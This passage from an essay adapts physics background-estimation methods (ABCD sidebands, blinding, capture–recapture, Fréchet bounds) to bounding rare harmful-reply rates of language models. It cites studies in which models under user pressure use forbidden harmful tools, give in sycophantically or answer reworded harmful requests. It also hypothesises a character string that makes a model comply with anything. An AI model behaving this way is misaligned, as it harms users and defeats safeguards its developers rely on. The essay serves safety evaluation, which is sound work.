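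On simulated events, the finished network's non-closure was below about 20 per cent over most of the plane, but larger near the edges, where some of the boxes were nearly empty.

Testing the network on real collisions was harder. The physicists had no separate set of collisions that resembled those in the search but contained no signal, so they used the sidebands. They joined boxes B and D, divided the result into four smaller boxes, and predicted the most signal-like of the four from the other three. They did the same with C and D, and with D alone. Then they moved the boundaries towards the signal region step by step, stopping when signal might make up more than 5 per cent of the events they were predicting.

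Data and simulation agreed well throughout, and the physicists assigned an uncertainty of 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the category. None of these tests included box A. The argument for trusting the method there is that the simulation matched the data in the sidebands, and that non-closure in the simulation changes slowly across the whole plane, including A. This is reasonable, but it depends on the simulation being right in A, where nobody has checked it.

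*A Numerical Rosenblatt Method for Forced Variable Independence* (Vavřička, Sýkora and Schott, 2025) describes a way to make a network's output independent of a second variable by adjusting the output after training instead of adding a penalty. For each value of the second variable, the method rescales the output so that background events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, this makes the two variables exactly independent. In a closure test on simulated collisions, the error in the estimated signal was about one part in a million. But the guarantee of independence covers only background that follows the same distribution as the sample used to work out the rescaling, and better mathematics would not remove this limit.

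### Where the closure test runs out of data

*Search for top squarks in final states with many light-flavor jets* (2025) used ABCDisCoTEC but still needed sixty correction factors (κ) from simulation, one for each number of jets in each version of the analysis. The factors ranged from 0.875 to 1.887. Where κ was 1.887, ABCD without the correction would have predicted only 53 per cent of the background.

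The simulation did well where the physicists could check it. In the version of the analysis with the largest κ, they assigned an uncertainty of only 8 per cent for the non-closure left in real data after the correction. But they derived this figure from the events with the fewest jets. They could not repeat the check with more jets, because too many of the events in the validation regions might have been signal, so they applied the same uncertainty to every number of jets.

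To allow for further errors at high jet counts, they varied the assumptions in the simulation and measured how κ changed. The added uncertainty was typically 10 to 20 per cent, but reached 96 per cent for one class of events with twelve or more jets. The estimate was therefore least certain at high jet counts, where a signal would stand out best. A developer would have the same difficulty with severe AI failures, since closure tests are only possible where failures are common enough to count.

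The search found no excess, which cast doubt on an earlier result. In 2021, CMS published a search for the same particles in collisions from the same years and reported a deviation of 2.8 standard deviations for a top squark with a mass of 400 gigaelectronvolts. Background alone would produce a deviation that large at any one mass about once in 400 tries. CMS estimated the background in that search by modelling how the number of background events falls as the number of jets rises, and the deviation came mainly from adjustments to the shape of that fall.

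In the new search, the physicists estimated the background separately for each number of jets and included two more classes of event. The deviation did not reappear, as one would expect if the old model was wrong, but the searches differed in several ways, so this is not proof.

The published record probably makes the method look better than it is. Physicists who find poor closure change their variables or retrain their networks, and they rarely publish the failed attempts. The CMS team needed about 1,000 rounds of training to reach its final ABCDisCoTEC network, though a later version that sets the strength of the penalties automatically needed about ten. A developer who tried sideband extrapolation once, on variables chosen by hand, should expect worse results than published searches report.

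### What blinding prevents

Physicists can try many versions of an analysis much more safely if they can't see which one gives the most exciting answer. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, show how little bias it takes to create a false signal. Suppose physicists start with 2,500 events and apply ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90 per cent of them. If they tune each rule so that it keeps 1 per cent too many events in the signal region, they get an apparent signal of about three standard deviations.

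Klein and Roodman also looked for signs of bias in past measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. New measurements tended to be closer to earlier published averages than to the value accepted later. Something other than bias could explain this, such as a flaw in a technique that several teams used. But nobody can measure this kind of bias afterwards, so the only remedy is to prevent it. Physicists on experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory did so around 1990 by hiding the signal region in a search for a rare kaon decay, and many others have since used the same method.

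As Klein and Roodman stress, blinding solves only this problem. It does not help when a background estimate is wrong for some other reason, as physicists looking for a different kaon decay found.

### Four events at KOTO

Physicists on the KOTO experiment at the Japan Proton Accelerator Research Complex are looking for neutral kaons that decay into a neutral pion and two neutrinos. Theory predicts about three such decays in every 100 billion kaon decays. The neutrinos escape and the pion turns into two photons, so the detector should record only the two photons.

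The physicists hid the region where they expected the signal and fixed their selection rules using data from outside it. They estimated the background separately for each process they knew could imitate the signal, mostly with simulations, and scaled some of these to match counts outside the hidden region. This was less direct than an ABCD estimate, but it also relied on neighbouring data to predict the background in the hidden region. According to *New physics implications of recent search* (2019), they expected 0.05 ± 0.02 background events and 0.05 genuine decays.

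When they looked at the signal region in the summer of 2019, they found four events. If the expected total of 0.10 events was right, the chance of seeing four or more was about one in 260,000. Theorists began working out what new physics might be responsible.

Ahn, Beckford and colleagues (2020), in *Study of the K_L → π⁰νν̄ Decay at the J-PARC KOTO Experiment*, report that a recheck of the analysis found one of the four events had been included by mistake. A wrong setting had shifted the recorded time of a hit that should have ruled it out. Blinding is supposed to discourage corrections after unblinding, but Shimizu (2020), in *Search for New Physics via the K_L → π⁰νν̄ decay*, justifies this one on the grounds that it involved no further tuning. The correction did not reconcile the count with the prediction, because the chance of seeing three or more events was still only about one in 6,500.

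The bigger problem was two sources of background that were not on the list. Neutral kaons sometimes hit the collimator, which narrows the beam, and produce charged kaons. A charged kaon can decay into a neutral pion, an electron and a neutrino, and if the detector misses the electron, the event looks like the signal. The physicists measured the number of charged kaons in a special run in 2020 and found three times as many as their simulation had predicted. They now expected 0.87 background events from charged kaons and another 0.26 from neutral kaons that had strayed to the edge of the beam and decayed into two photons.

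With these included, the background came to 1.22 ± 0.26 events. The chance of seeing three or more events from background alone was then about one in eight, so they no longer needed another explanation. The new data were 1.8 times as sensitive as KOTO's previous search, but gave a weaker upper limit on how often the decay happens, at 4.9 per billion decays instead of 3.0.

The final background estimate was about 24 times the one KOTO had before unblinding. The original uncertainty of ±0.02 covered errors in the processes on the list, but not processes missing from it, and the data outside the hidden region had not revealed the omission. The physicists discovered it because they looked inside the hidden region and counted the events. If they had relied on the prediction instead of counting, as a developer would like to do before releasing a model, they might never have found it.

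Once the physicists knew about the charged kaons, they added a thin detector upstream to catch charged particles, which cut this background by a factor of 13, according to *Workshop summary -- Kaons@CERN 2023* (2023). For the data collected in 2021, *Search for the K_L → π⁰νν̄ Decay at the J-PARC KOTO Experiment* (2024) gives a total background of 0.252 events, and this time the signal region contained no events.

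### Salt instead of a hidden box

One objection to blinding is that it can hide surprises. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare pion decay. An earlier experiment had set a limit of about one in a million, so the team concentrated on reducing the background. Then they heard that a rival experiment had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand. The signal was in their own data too, and they could have seen it on the first day.

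The physicists running LUX, the dark matter search mentioned earlier, worried about background events. They had built the detector in a cleanroom, filled it with purified liquid, shielded it and installed it under a mile of rock, but a few stray particles still got in. When background events are this rare, the hidden region may contain the only examples of a particular kind, so physicists might not find out what their model is missing until they unblind the data, as happened at KOTO.

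LUX instead mixed fake signals into the data, a method known as "salting". According to Symmetry, the fakes came from scientists who were not working on the analysis. The analysts could examine every event, including any strange ones that pointed to an unknown background. But they could not easily steer the result towards a discovery, because any promising event might be a fake.

Salting data with fake events has drawbacks. Some physicists resent spending time on events that turn out to be fake. The fakes also have to be good enough that nobody can pick them out, so the people making them must know beforehand what a real signal would look like.

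## The same calculation applied to a language model

Nobody seems to have published a study that runs the full method on a language model, which means choosing two variables, predicting a rare cell, and checking the prediction where testers can count the cell directly. The most similar methods extrapolate differently. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, deliberately make a model worse, measure its failures while they are common, and follow the trend back to the real model. They extrapolate from other models, whereas a sideband method would extrapolate from other prompts or replies from the same model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reviews several more methods, including some that make rare outputs more frequent and then correct the estimate for the change.

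The ABCD estimate could be carried over in two ways, depending on whether the tester sorts the prompts or the replies.

### Sorting the prompts

With input axes, the tester sorts prompts by two properties, such as how grave the request is and how hard the user presses for it. Each cell has a failure rate, which is the share of its prompts that get an unacceptable reply. The method assumes that the rate p at gravity g and pressure u factorises:

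p(g, u) = a(g) × b(u)

In words, pressure multiplies the failure rate by the same factor however grave the request is. The factors then cancel as they did for the collisions, leaving

p_A = p_B × p_C / p_D

This formula uses failure rates where the physicists' formula uses event counts. Physicists at a collider don't choose how many events fall in each box, but a tester chooses how many prompts to send in each cell, so a cell may contain many failures simply because it received many prompts.

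Being able to choose the sample size is mostly an advantage. Physicists with eight events in their smallest sideband have to wait for more collisions, while a tester can send more prompts. But the collider also produces the right mixture of events in each box, and a tester has to put that mixture together themselves.

A cell's failure rate is an average over prompts whose individual rates may differ greatly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested, and estimated how often each version would get a harmful reply. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering it harmfully, but for the worst rewording the chance was 19 per cent. A tester who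 used different requests in the pressed and unpressed cells could therefore easily mistake a difference in wording for an effect of pressure.

The obvious remedy is to use every request twice. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) did this with harmful requests in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, sending each one with and without a fixed suffix that urged the model to comply.

### Sorting the replies

With output axes, the tester treats a harmful reply as two partial failures that happen together, such as agreeing to a dangerous request and giving instructions accurate enough to work. The tester sends one stream of prompts and checks every reply for both. Cell A holds the replies with both, B and C hold those with only one, and D holds those with neither.

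Angell and colleagues already define some failures as combinations of conditions. They counted a reply as sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with the user too readily, only if a grader gave it at least 50 out of 100 for sycophancy and at least 50 for coherence. They did not use the rates at which replies met each threshold separately to predict the rate at which replies met both.

This version is closer to physics, because the tester doesn't choose how many replies land in each box and the original formula with counts applies. However, box D now contains nearly all of the model's ordinary, harmless replies, whereas in physics it contains background events like those in the other boxes. With D so large, the formula amounts to multiplying two probabilities. If each partial failure occurs in one reply in a thousand, and the two are independent, they occur together in one reply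 in a million.

Independence is harder to defend for replies than for collisions. Kasieczka and colleagues point out that physicists can sometimes guarantee it by taking their two variables from separate detectors, or from particles produced independently of each other. But both properties of a reply come from the same text, and a prompt that gets past the model's refusals may well draw out better instructions too. A tester can at least use a separate grader for each property, so that one grader's mistakes don't create a false correlation.

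### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A tester wants to know how often a model complies with grave requests from users who ask once and don't insist. The tester sends 10,000 prompts to the cell where failures are most common and a million to each of the other two sidebands.

| | User presses | User does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Minor request | D: 1,000 failures in 10,000 prompts (0.1) | C: 100 failures in 1 million prompts (10⁻⁴) |
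| Grave request | B: 100 failures in 1 million prompts (10⁻⁴) | A: to predict |

For minor requests, failures are 1,000 times rarer without the pressure. If the same is true for grave requests, then

p_A = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁷

or one failure in ten million prompts. The uncertainty follows from the numbers of failures, as in the physics example:

√(1/100 + 1/100 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.145

The relative standard error is therefore about 15 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from B and C, so sending more prompts to D would hardly reduce it.

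The tester has used about 2 million prompts. By the rule of three, setting an upper limit of 10⁻⁷ directly would take 30 million prompts in cell A without a failure. That comparison understates the reduction in prompts, because measuring the rate itself with a 15 per cent error would take nearly 50 failures, and so almost 500 million prompts.

The reduction in prompts is valid only if the rates factorise. The 2 million prompts support an estimate, not a certificate. The 15 per cent covers only chance variation in the three counts. If the interaction factor κ is not 1, the true rate is κ × 10⁻⁷.

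The estimate also applies only to prompts like the ones the tester used. To convert it into failures per day, the tester would need to know how many grave, unpressed requests users send each day.

### Choosing the axes

A good axis changes the failure rate a lot; otherwise the sidebands will contain nearly as few failures as the cell the tester cannot measure. Pressure had a clear effect in *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which gave twelve models tasks that they could complete with either a safe tool or a forbidden, harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error, and up to twelve increasingly urgent messages pressed the model to complete the task. On average, the models used the harmful tool in 19 per cent of scenarios without these messages and 47 per cent with them. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest proportional rise, from 3.7 to 77.8 per cent, a factor of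 21. The factor of 1,000 needed in the invented example therefore looks optimistic.

The pressure axis may also become less useful with newer models. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models in fixed conversations in which, for instance, a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 or begs for a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take. Newer models gave in less often, which would leave a tester with fewer failures in B and D to extrapolate from.

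"Unpressed" also needs a definition, because a second message from the user may change the model's answer even if it contains no pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses two baselines, one with no extra remark and one in which the user says they have been looking at the question again this evening. A tester should choose the baseline that matches the real use they want to predict.

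The wording of the pressure also matters. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two people each wrote six new pressure messages, and three small models answered factual questions under each message. On average, the models' failure rates were 13 to 29 percentage points lower under the new messages than under the standard one, depending on the model. If wording has the same proportional effect on minor and grave requests, it cancels out of the estimate, but only if the tester uses the same messages in B and D.

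The seriousness of a request is harder to measure. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models as a group declined 47 per cent of requests for specialised advice and about 95 per cent of those concerning violent crimes. But versions of Claude Opus 4.6 declined only 50 per cent of requests concerning indiscriminate weapons, which most people would consider serious. A tester who ranks requests by potential harm should not assume that failure rates fall as harm rises.

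Finally, the tester must remeasure all three sidebands whenever the model changes. Wang and colleagues found that one change to the training of their largest model improved its refusal rate under pressure 4.9 times as much, in percentage points, as its refusal rate on plain requests. A pressure factor measured on one version may therefore be wrong for the next.

### A closure test on middling requests

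The tester can check the factorisation one step short of cell A, using requests of middling gravity. Suppose that 10,000 of these, with pressure, produce 100 failures, a rate of 10⁻². The prediction for middling requests without pressure is then

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

Failures at this rate are frequent enough to count, since three million middling, unpressed prompts should produce 30. The prediction is uncertain by about 4 failures and the count by about 5, so if the assumption holds, the count should fall between 16 and 44 about 95 per cent of the time. The test brings the total to about 5 million prompts, still only a sixth of the 30 million.

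The tester should fix the prompts, the grader and the acceptable range before counting, for the same reason that physicists blind their analyses. Even then, a pass would be fairly weak evidence, because if κ were 1.5 at middling gravity, the test would produce 45 failures on average and the model would still pass nearly half the time.

A second closure test could use grave requests with mild pressure, which border cell A on the other side. Neither test uses inputs from A, so both would miss a failure confined to that cell.

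The results of *PropensityBench* allow a rough version of such a test, although Sehwag and colleagues did not run one. They tried every scenario both with an alarming name for the harmful tool and with an innocent one. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool in 72.4 per cent of scenarios when the name was innocent and in 31.3 per cent when it was alarming. In biosecurity, it used the innocently named tool in 36.5 per cent of scenarios. If the rates factorise, the predicted rate for the alarmingly named tool in biosecurity is 36.5 × 31.3 / 72.4 ≈ 15.8 per cent, but the actual rate was 4.3 per cent.

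The same calculation gives too high a figure for all twelve models, by between 5 per cent and a factor of 3.7. For a safety estimate, too high is better than too low, but there is no reason to expect the calculation to overestimate rare failures too.

Part of the error arises because these failures are so common. No rate can exceed 100 per cent, so a factor that holds at low rates can't hold at high ones. Odds, p/(1 − p), have no upper limit, and using them instead of rates in the formula lowers the prediction for o4-mini to 9 per cent. In the invented example, the same change would lower the estimate by only 10 per cent. A tester should still avoid a D cell in which the model fails most of the time.

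### When a hundred failures are really ten

The 15 per cent error in the example assumes that every prompt is an independent trial, but repeated prompts are not independent. Parikh ran each conversation twice on each model, and in about 90 per cent of cases the model either gave in both times or held out both times. Models gave in to 22 per cent of the conversations in his first set, so independent runs would have matched only about 66 per cent of the time.

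Suppose the tester sent each prompt many times and a few bad prompts failed repeatedly, so that the failures in the example came in groups of ten. A hundred failures would then give about as much information as ten independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 15 to 46 per cent. Reusing pressure messages causes the same problem, because a million prompts built from a dozen messages still give a sample size of only twelve for the effect of pressure.

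Writing more prompts is usually better than repeating the same ones. The tester can also get a more realistic error bar by resampling whole requests, keeping all versions of each request together, and measuring how much the estimate varies.

### Graders in nearly empty cells

Two million replies are too many for people to read, so a tester would probably have a language model grade them. In cells B and C, the grader would have to detect failures that occur once in 10,000 replies.

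Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, have the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate how much of what users see breaks the site's rules. If the true rate is θ, and the grader catches a share r of the violations but wrongly flags a share f of everything else, the measured rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ)

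When violations are rare, a grader's false alarms can make up much of the measured violation rate. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of acceptable items roughly doubles the measured rate.

In the invented example, one false alarm per 10,000 acceptable replies would double the measured rates in B and C while barely changing D, making the estimate four times too high. With one false alarm per thousand, it would be 120 times too high. Ordinary checks of a grader can't rule out false-alarm rates this low. Parikh compared his automated graders with his own labels on 198 conversations, which is enough for common behaviour. But even if every label had matched, he could not have shown that the false-alarm rate was below about 1.5 per cent.

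False alarms affect direct testing even more. With one false alarm per 10,000 replies, 30 million prompts in cell A would produce 3,000 false alarms and, at a true rate of 10⁻⁷, three real failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold in such a test to f + (r − f) × α, where f is the grader's false-alarm rate, r is the share of failures it catches, and α is the failure rate the tester wants to rule out. If the grader catches 90 per cent of failures, the threshold becomes 1.0009 × 10⁻⁴. Distinguishing this from the 1.0000 × 10⁻⁴ that false alarms alone produce would take tens of billions of prompts.

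People can recheck the replies that the grader flags. In the example, there would be about 1,400 of them across the three sidebands, few enough to read.

Missed failures are a worse problem. They do little harm if the grader catches the same share r of failures in B, C and D, because the estimate is then multiplied by r × r / r = r. A grader that catches 80 per cent of failures makes the estimate 20 per cent too low. But if it catches 90 per cent of the failures in D, where they may be blatant, and only half of those in B and C, the estimate is 3.6 times too low.

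Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring a grader's errors on a sample drawn the same way as the main one, since the errors may depend on how risky the content is. In cell D this is easy, because someone who read 1,000 of the unflagged replies would find about 11 missed failures. In B, with 50 missed failures among a million replies, they would have to read about 20,000 replies to find one. In practice the tester would have to assume that the grader does as well in B and C as in D, which is another extrapolation from a common case to a rare one.

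That assumption can fail badly. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one case it flagged nothing. No formula can recover the true rate from a judge that flags nothing, so the tester needs independent human labels.

### What the prediction is for

Physicists predict the background so that they can detect any departure from it when they unblind the data. Someone who claims that a model is safe is asserting that there is no departure, often without enough data to check.

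In the example, the tester could spend another 2 million prompts on cell A itself. If the estimate is right, there is an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be 14 per cent. A run with no failures would give a direct upper limit of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 15 times the estimate. The extra prompts would probably still be worth running, because they could expose a very large error in the estimate.

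This reversal also makes scarce data more dangerous. Physicists with too few events can't claim a discovery, but a tester with too few failures can nearly always report that the results are "consistent with the prediction", because with so little data almost any result would be. Testers should therefore start by assuming that the failure rate is too high, and claim that the model is safe only if they have enough data to reject that assumption.

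Suppose a separate mechanism causes extra failures in A. If some of its failures also occur in B or C, this signal in the sidebands raises the prediction. That can hide a discovery in physics, but it makes a safety estimate more cautious.

The estimate may still be too low. In the notation used earlier, the leaked failures raise it by a fraction δ_B + δ_C − δ_D, while the mechanism raises the true rate by a fraction δ_A. The estimate reaches the true rate only if the first fraction is at least as large as the second, so the normalised contamination r of Kasieczka and colleagues (not the grader's r) must be at least 1. Physicists want this r to be far below 1. If the mechanism doubles the failures in A and adds 10 per cent to those in B, the estimate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ but the true rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷.

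Extra failures in D push the estimate down, because D is in the denominator. Physicists can usually ignore this, but in the example D is the cell where the model fails most often, and probably in the greatest variety of ways. If half of D's failures were of a kind that occurs only when users press for something minor, such as agreeing to a white lie to calm someone down, the estimate would be half what the other failures imply. A cautious tester should leave doubtful failures out of D and keep them in B and C.

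## What correlation does to the estimate, and what can still be bounded

The tester in the invented example predicted one failure in ten million prompts. How far off that is depends entirely on the interaction factor κ, the true value in the signal region divided by the ABCD estimate. Written out in counts,

κ = (N_A × N_D) / (N_B × N_C)

and for failure rates the formula is the same with p in place of N. If pressure from the user makes failures 1,000 times more common for minor requests but only 100 times more common for grave ones, κ is 10 and the estimate is ten times too low.

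A plain ABCD estimate assumes that κ is 1. The counts in B, C and D cannot test that assumption, because κ also depends on N_A. There is also little reason to expect κ to be 1. Vavřička and colleagues point out that everything physicists measure about a collision comes from the same debris, so some correlation is normal.

### Two correlated scores

Suppose a tester scores every reply on how fully it complies with a dangerous request and how accurate its instructions are. Both scores follow a normal distribution, and a reply fails on a score if that score is more than three standard deviations above the average. Each type of failure then occurs in one reply in 741. Multiplying the two rates gives one reply in 549,000 that fails on both scores, which is correct only if the scores are independent.

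| Correlation between the scores | Replies that fail on both | Compared with the product | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 549,000 | the same | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 87,000 | 6.3 times | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 12,000 | 45 times | 51 |

(κ is slightly larger than the ratio beside it because correlation also moves replies out of boxes B and C, which lowers the estimate.)

These correlations are modest. At 0.5, one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other, and many people would dismiss 0.2 as negligible. The earlier error term for weak dependence doesn't apply here, because it holds only if the dependence changes slowly from one narrow region to the next.

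### One cause for both failures

A hidden common cause can distort the estimate more and be harder to detect. Suppose two partial failures each occur in one reply in 10,000. In one reply in 100,000, the model is in an unusual state that always triggers both failures, perhaps because a garbled prompt has made it misidentify who is speaking. Otherwise the failures are independent.

The linear correlation between the two failures is only 0.1, and the product of their rates is 10⁻⁸. The true rate of double failures is just over 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher, and κ is about 1,200.

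The tester could hardly detect the state from the single rates. Without it, each failure would occur at a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, so the tester would expect 90 failures of each kind in a million replies instead of 100. That difference is about the size of the chance variation in such a count, which is also about 10. The tester also has no way of knowing that the expected count without the state is 90.

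Looking for double failures directly would work much better, since about 300,000 replies would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But a tester who believed the figure of 10⁻⁸ would expect to need 300 million replies, and might not try.

The version that sorts prompts has the same weakness. Suppose one in a million prompts in every cell contains an odd string of characters that makes the model comply with anything. In the four-cell example, the string would cause one of the hundred failures in B and one of the hundred in C. In cell A it would raise the failure rate from 10⁻⁷ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so κ would be 11.

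Physicists have traced values of κ above 1 to common causes of this kind. The CMS paper *Search for supersymmetry in pp collisions* (2019) used one variable based on the masses of large jets and another based partly on missing momentum. When the detector mismeasures a jet, the error creates false missing momentum, which raises the second variable. These events also tend to contain more jet activity, which raises the first. The simulated κ was close to 1 for moderate jet masses and slightly above 1 for high ones.

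### What follows from weaker assumptions

Testers who can't defend κ = 1 may still defend a weaker assumption. In the four-cell example, the failure rates were 10⁻⁴ in B (grave, pressed) and C (minor, unpressed), and 0.1 in D (minor, pressed). The table shows what each assumption implies for A, ignoring chance variation in the counts.

| Assumption | What follows for p_A | In the example | Equivalent claim about κ |
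|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | anything up to 1 | at most 10 million |
| Failures become rarer along each axis | at most the smaller of p_B and p_C | at most 10⁻⁴ | at most 1,000 |
| κ is at most K | at most K × p_B × p_C / p_D | at most 10⁻⁶ if K = 10 | at most 10 |
| The rates factorise | equal to p_B × p_C / p_D | 10⁻⁷ | exactly 1 |

Without an assumption linking A to the sidebands, the sideband counts put no limit on the failure rate in A, because a model could fail on every prompt in A without changing any count elsewhere.

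The second assumption is that neither removing the pressure nor making the request graver ever makes failures more common. The rate in A then can't exceed the rate in either neighbouring cell. Claude Opus 4.6's low refusal rate for requests concerning indiscriminate weapons, mentioned earlier, suggests this assumption may fail. The tester can check that failures become rarer from D to B and from D to C, but not that they become rarer still from B or C to A.

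Even if it holds, the limit of 10⁻⁴ is a thousand times higher than the estimate of 10⁻⁷. To lower the limit to the estimate, the tester has to know how gravity and pressure act together, which means knowing something about κ.

For a safety claim, it is enough that κ is at most 1, meaning that removing the pressure helps at least as much with grave requests as with minor ones. The rough test on PropensityBench gave a κ below 1 for every model, but failures there were so common that the test could not have detected a hidden cause adding one failure in a million prompts.

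Chance variation slightly raises each limit. With K = 10, the 95 per cent upper limit rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The choice of K affects the limit far more, and no amount of sideband data can determine K.

### The smaller of two rates

If the tester sorts replies instead of prompts, one limit does hold without any assumption about dependence. A reply that fails in both ways has, among other things, failed in the first way. Double failures therefore can't be more common than the first failure alone, or than the second:

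P(both) ≤ the smaller of P(first) and P(second)

This is the upper Fréchet bound. The corresponding lower bound, P(first) + P(second) − 1, is negative for rare failures, so it adds no information. In the common-cause example, the upper bound is 10⁻⁴. The true rate of 10⁻⁵ is below it, while the product rule's estimate of 10⁻⁸ was a thousand times too low.

*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives the Fréchet bound for any number of events as the smallest of their individual rates. Three failures that each occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ would coincide once in a trillion replies if they were independent, but the bound, which doesn't assume independence, is still 10⁻⁴. Adding a third safeguard that fails as often as the other two therefore doesn't lower the bound, because all three might always fail together.

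The Fréchet bound requires the full rate of each partial failure, including replies that failed both ways. If a tester graded all n replies in one sample for both failures and found box A empty, that would give a direct limit of 3/n, which is lower than the Fréchet bound once each partial failure has occurred more than three times. The Fréchet bound is therefore mainly useful when testers measured the partial failures separately. For instance, one team might know how often a model attempts something forbidden, and another how often a monitor misses such attempts. The bound holds only if both rates refer to the same population of cases.

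*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends this reasoning to whole risk models with many uncertain inputs. If an analyst assumes independence or specifies a copula, a formula for how the inputs vary together, each combination of inputs has a single probability. An analyst who doesn't know how the inputs depend on each other has to search every set of joint probabilities that agrees with the inputs' individual distributions, and report the best and worst results. In Iskandar's worked example, ignoring or simplifying the dependence made the range of plausible outcomes look narrower.

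Partial knowledge of how failures depend on one another can tighten the limit, as *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) explains for financial and insurance risks. If testers have found that two particular failures occur together in one reply in a million, those two and a third can't all occur together more often than that.

### More than two axes

A tester might hope to avoid the assumption by adding more axes. Log-linear models, which statisticians use for tables of counts, show what happens. Let g be 1 for grave requests and 0 for minor ones, and let u be 1 if the user does not press and 0 if they do. Any four failure rates above zero fit the equation

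log p = α₀ + α₁g + α₂u + α₃gu

exactly, for some choice of the four coefficients. The last coefficient, the interaction, is the logarithm of κ. Since the tester has measured only three cells, three equations have to determine four unknowns. The ABCD method solves this by setting α₃ to zero.

Adding a third axis, such as whether the developer has switched off the model's safeguards, gives eight cells and eight coefficients. The tester can measure seven of the cells. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives the corresponding equation and sets the last coefficient, the three-way interaction, to zero. In the example, κ then need not be 1 but must be the same with and without the safeguards. The tester could measure κ on the unprotected model, where even grave, unpressed requests might produce enough failures to count, and use it to correct the estimate for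 the protected model.

That is an improvement, because the tester no longer has to guess κ. But the new assumption also concerns the missing cell, and it would be wrong if the safeguards worked less well on the requests in that cell. With k axes there are 2ᵏ coefficients but only 2ᵏ − 1 measured cells, so one coefficient is always undetermined. The tester has to fix it by assumption, usually by setting the highest-order interaction to zero.

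The assumption also becomes harder to judge as axes are added. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, note that with four variables it concerns ratios of odds ratios. Few people have an intuition for whether such a ratio should be above or below 1. With 100 failures in every measured cell, the standard error also grows, from 17 per cent for two axes to 26 per cent for three and 39 per cent for four.

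### People on no list

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues wrote about capture–recapture, a method for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. The number of fish caught neither time is unknown, but if the two catches are independent, it equals the number caught only the first time, multiplied by the number caught only the second time, divided by the number caught both times. This is the ABCD formula, with the uncaught fish in box A.

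Researchers use the same method on lists of people. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues reanalysed four lists of civilians killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999, which together contained 4,400 deaths. Human Rights Watch and an American Bar Association project had both compiled lists from interviews with refugees. Of the recorded deaths, 577 were on the first of these lists but not the second, 1,420 were on the second but not the first, and 108 were on both. If the two lists are independent, the number of deaths on neither is

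577 × 1,420 / 108 ≈ 7,586

which makes 9,691 deaths in all, with a 95 per cent interval from 8,074 to 11,308. (The other two lists contained 2,295 of the 7,586.)

An earlier analysis used all four lists and assumed the four-way interaction was zero. On the same data, that assumption gives 16,941 deaths, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. We can't tell from the recorded deaths which assumption is right, because the assumptions differ only in how they relate recorded deaths to unrecorded ones.

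Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower figure because of how the two lists were compiled, which the counts alone don't show. The two organisations interviewed refugees in similar places, and neither tried to include or exclude people who had spoken to the other. But Human Rights Watch chose some areas because of reports of abuses there, so a death on its list might be more likely to appear on the other list. They therefore recalculated the total for several degrees of dependence. A κ of 1.1 raises it to 10,534, and a κ of 1.4 to 12,942. The total would reach the figure from the earlier analysis at a κ of about 2.

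They advise researchers not to produce an estimate if no assumption suits the data, which would be sensible for AI developers too. A tester who can't defend any limit on κ can still report the three measured rates and leave the fourth cell blank.

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) assumes a limit on the dependence between samples instead of a specific value. It estimates how many people inject drugs in Brussels from three samples that might be related, since someone who seeks medical care may also be more likely to seek social services. In cancer registries, severity is a common cause of the kind described above, because death certificates and hospital records both tend to include the more severe cases.

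Sun and colleagues prove that if the logarithm of the interaction factor is between −γ and γ, the missing count is between e^(−γ) and e^γ times the usual estimate. This is the third row of the table above, with K = e^γ. They also construct confidence intervals that allow for chance variation. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) sets a similar limit for cases where some people are easier to find than others. Both bounds depend on an assumed limit, which has to come from knowledge of how people got onto the lists.

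### How large κ would have to be

Researchers who study cause and effect also have a missing cell, because they never see the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial can show how outcomes are distributed with the treatment and without it, but not how often each pair of outcomes would occur in the same person. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) applies the Fréchet bounds to this problem.

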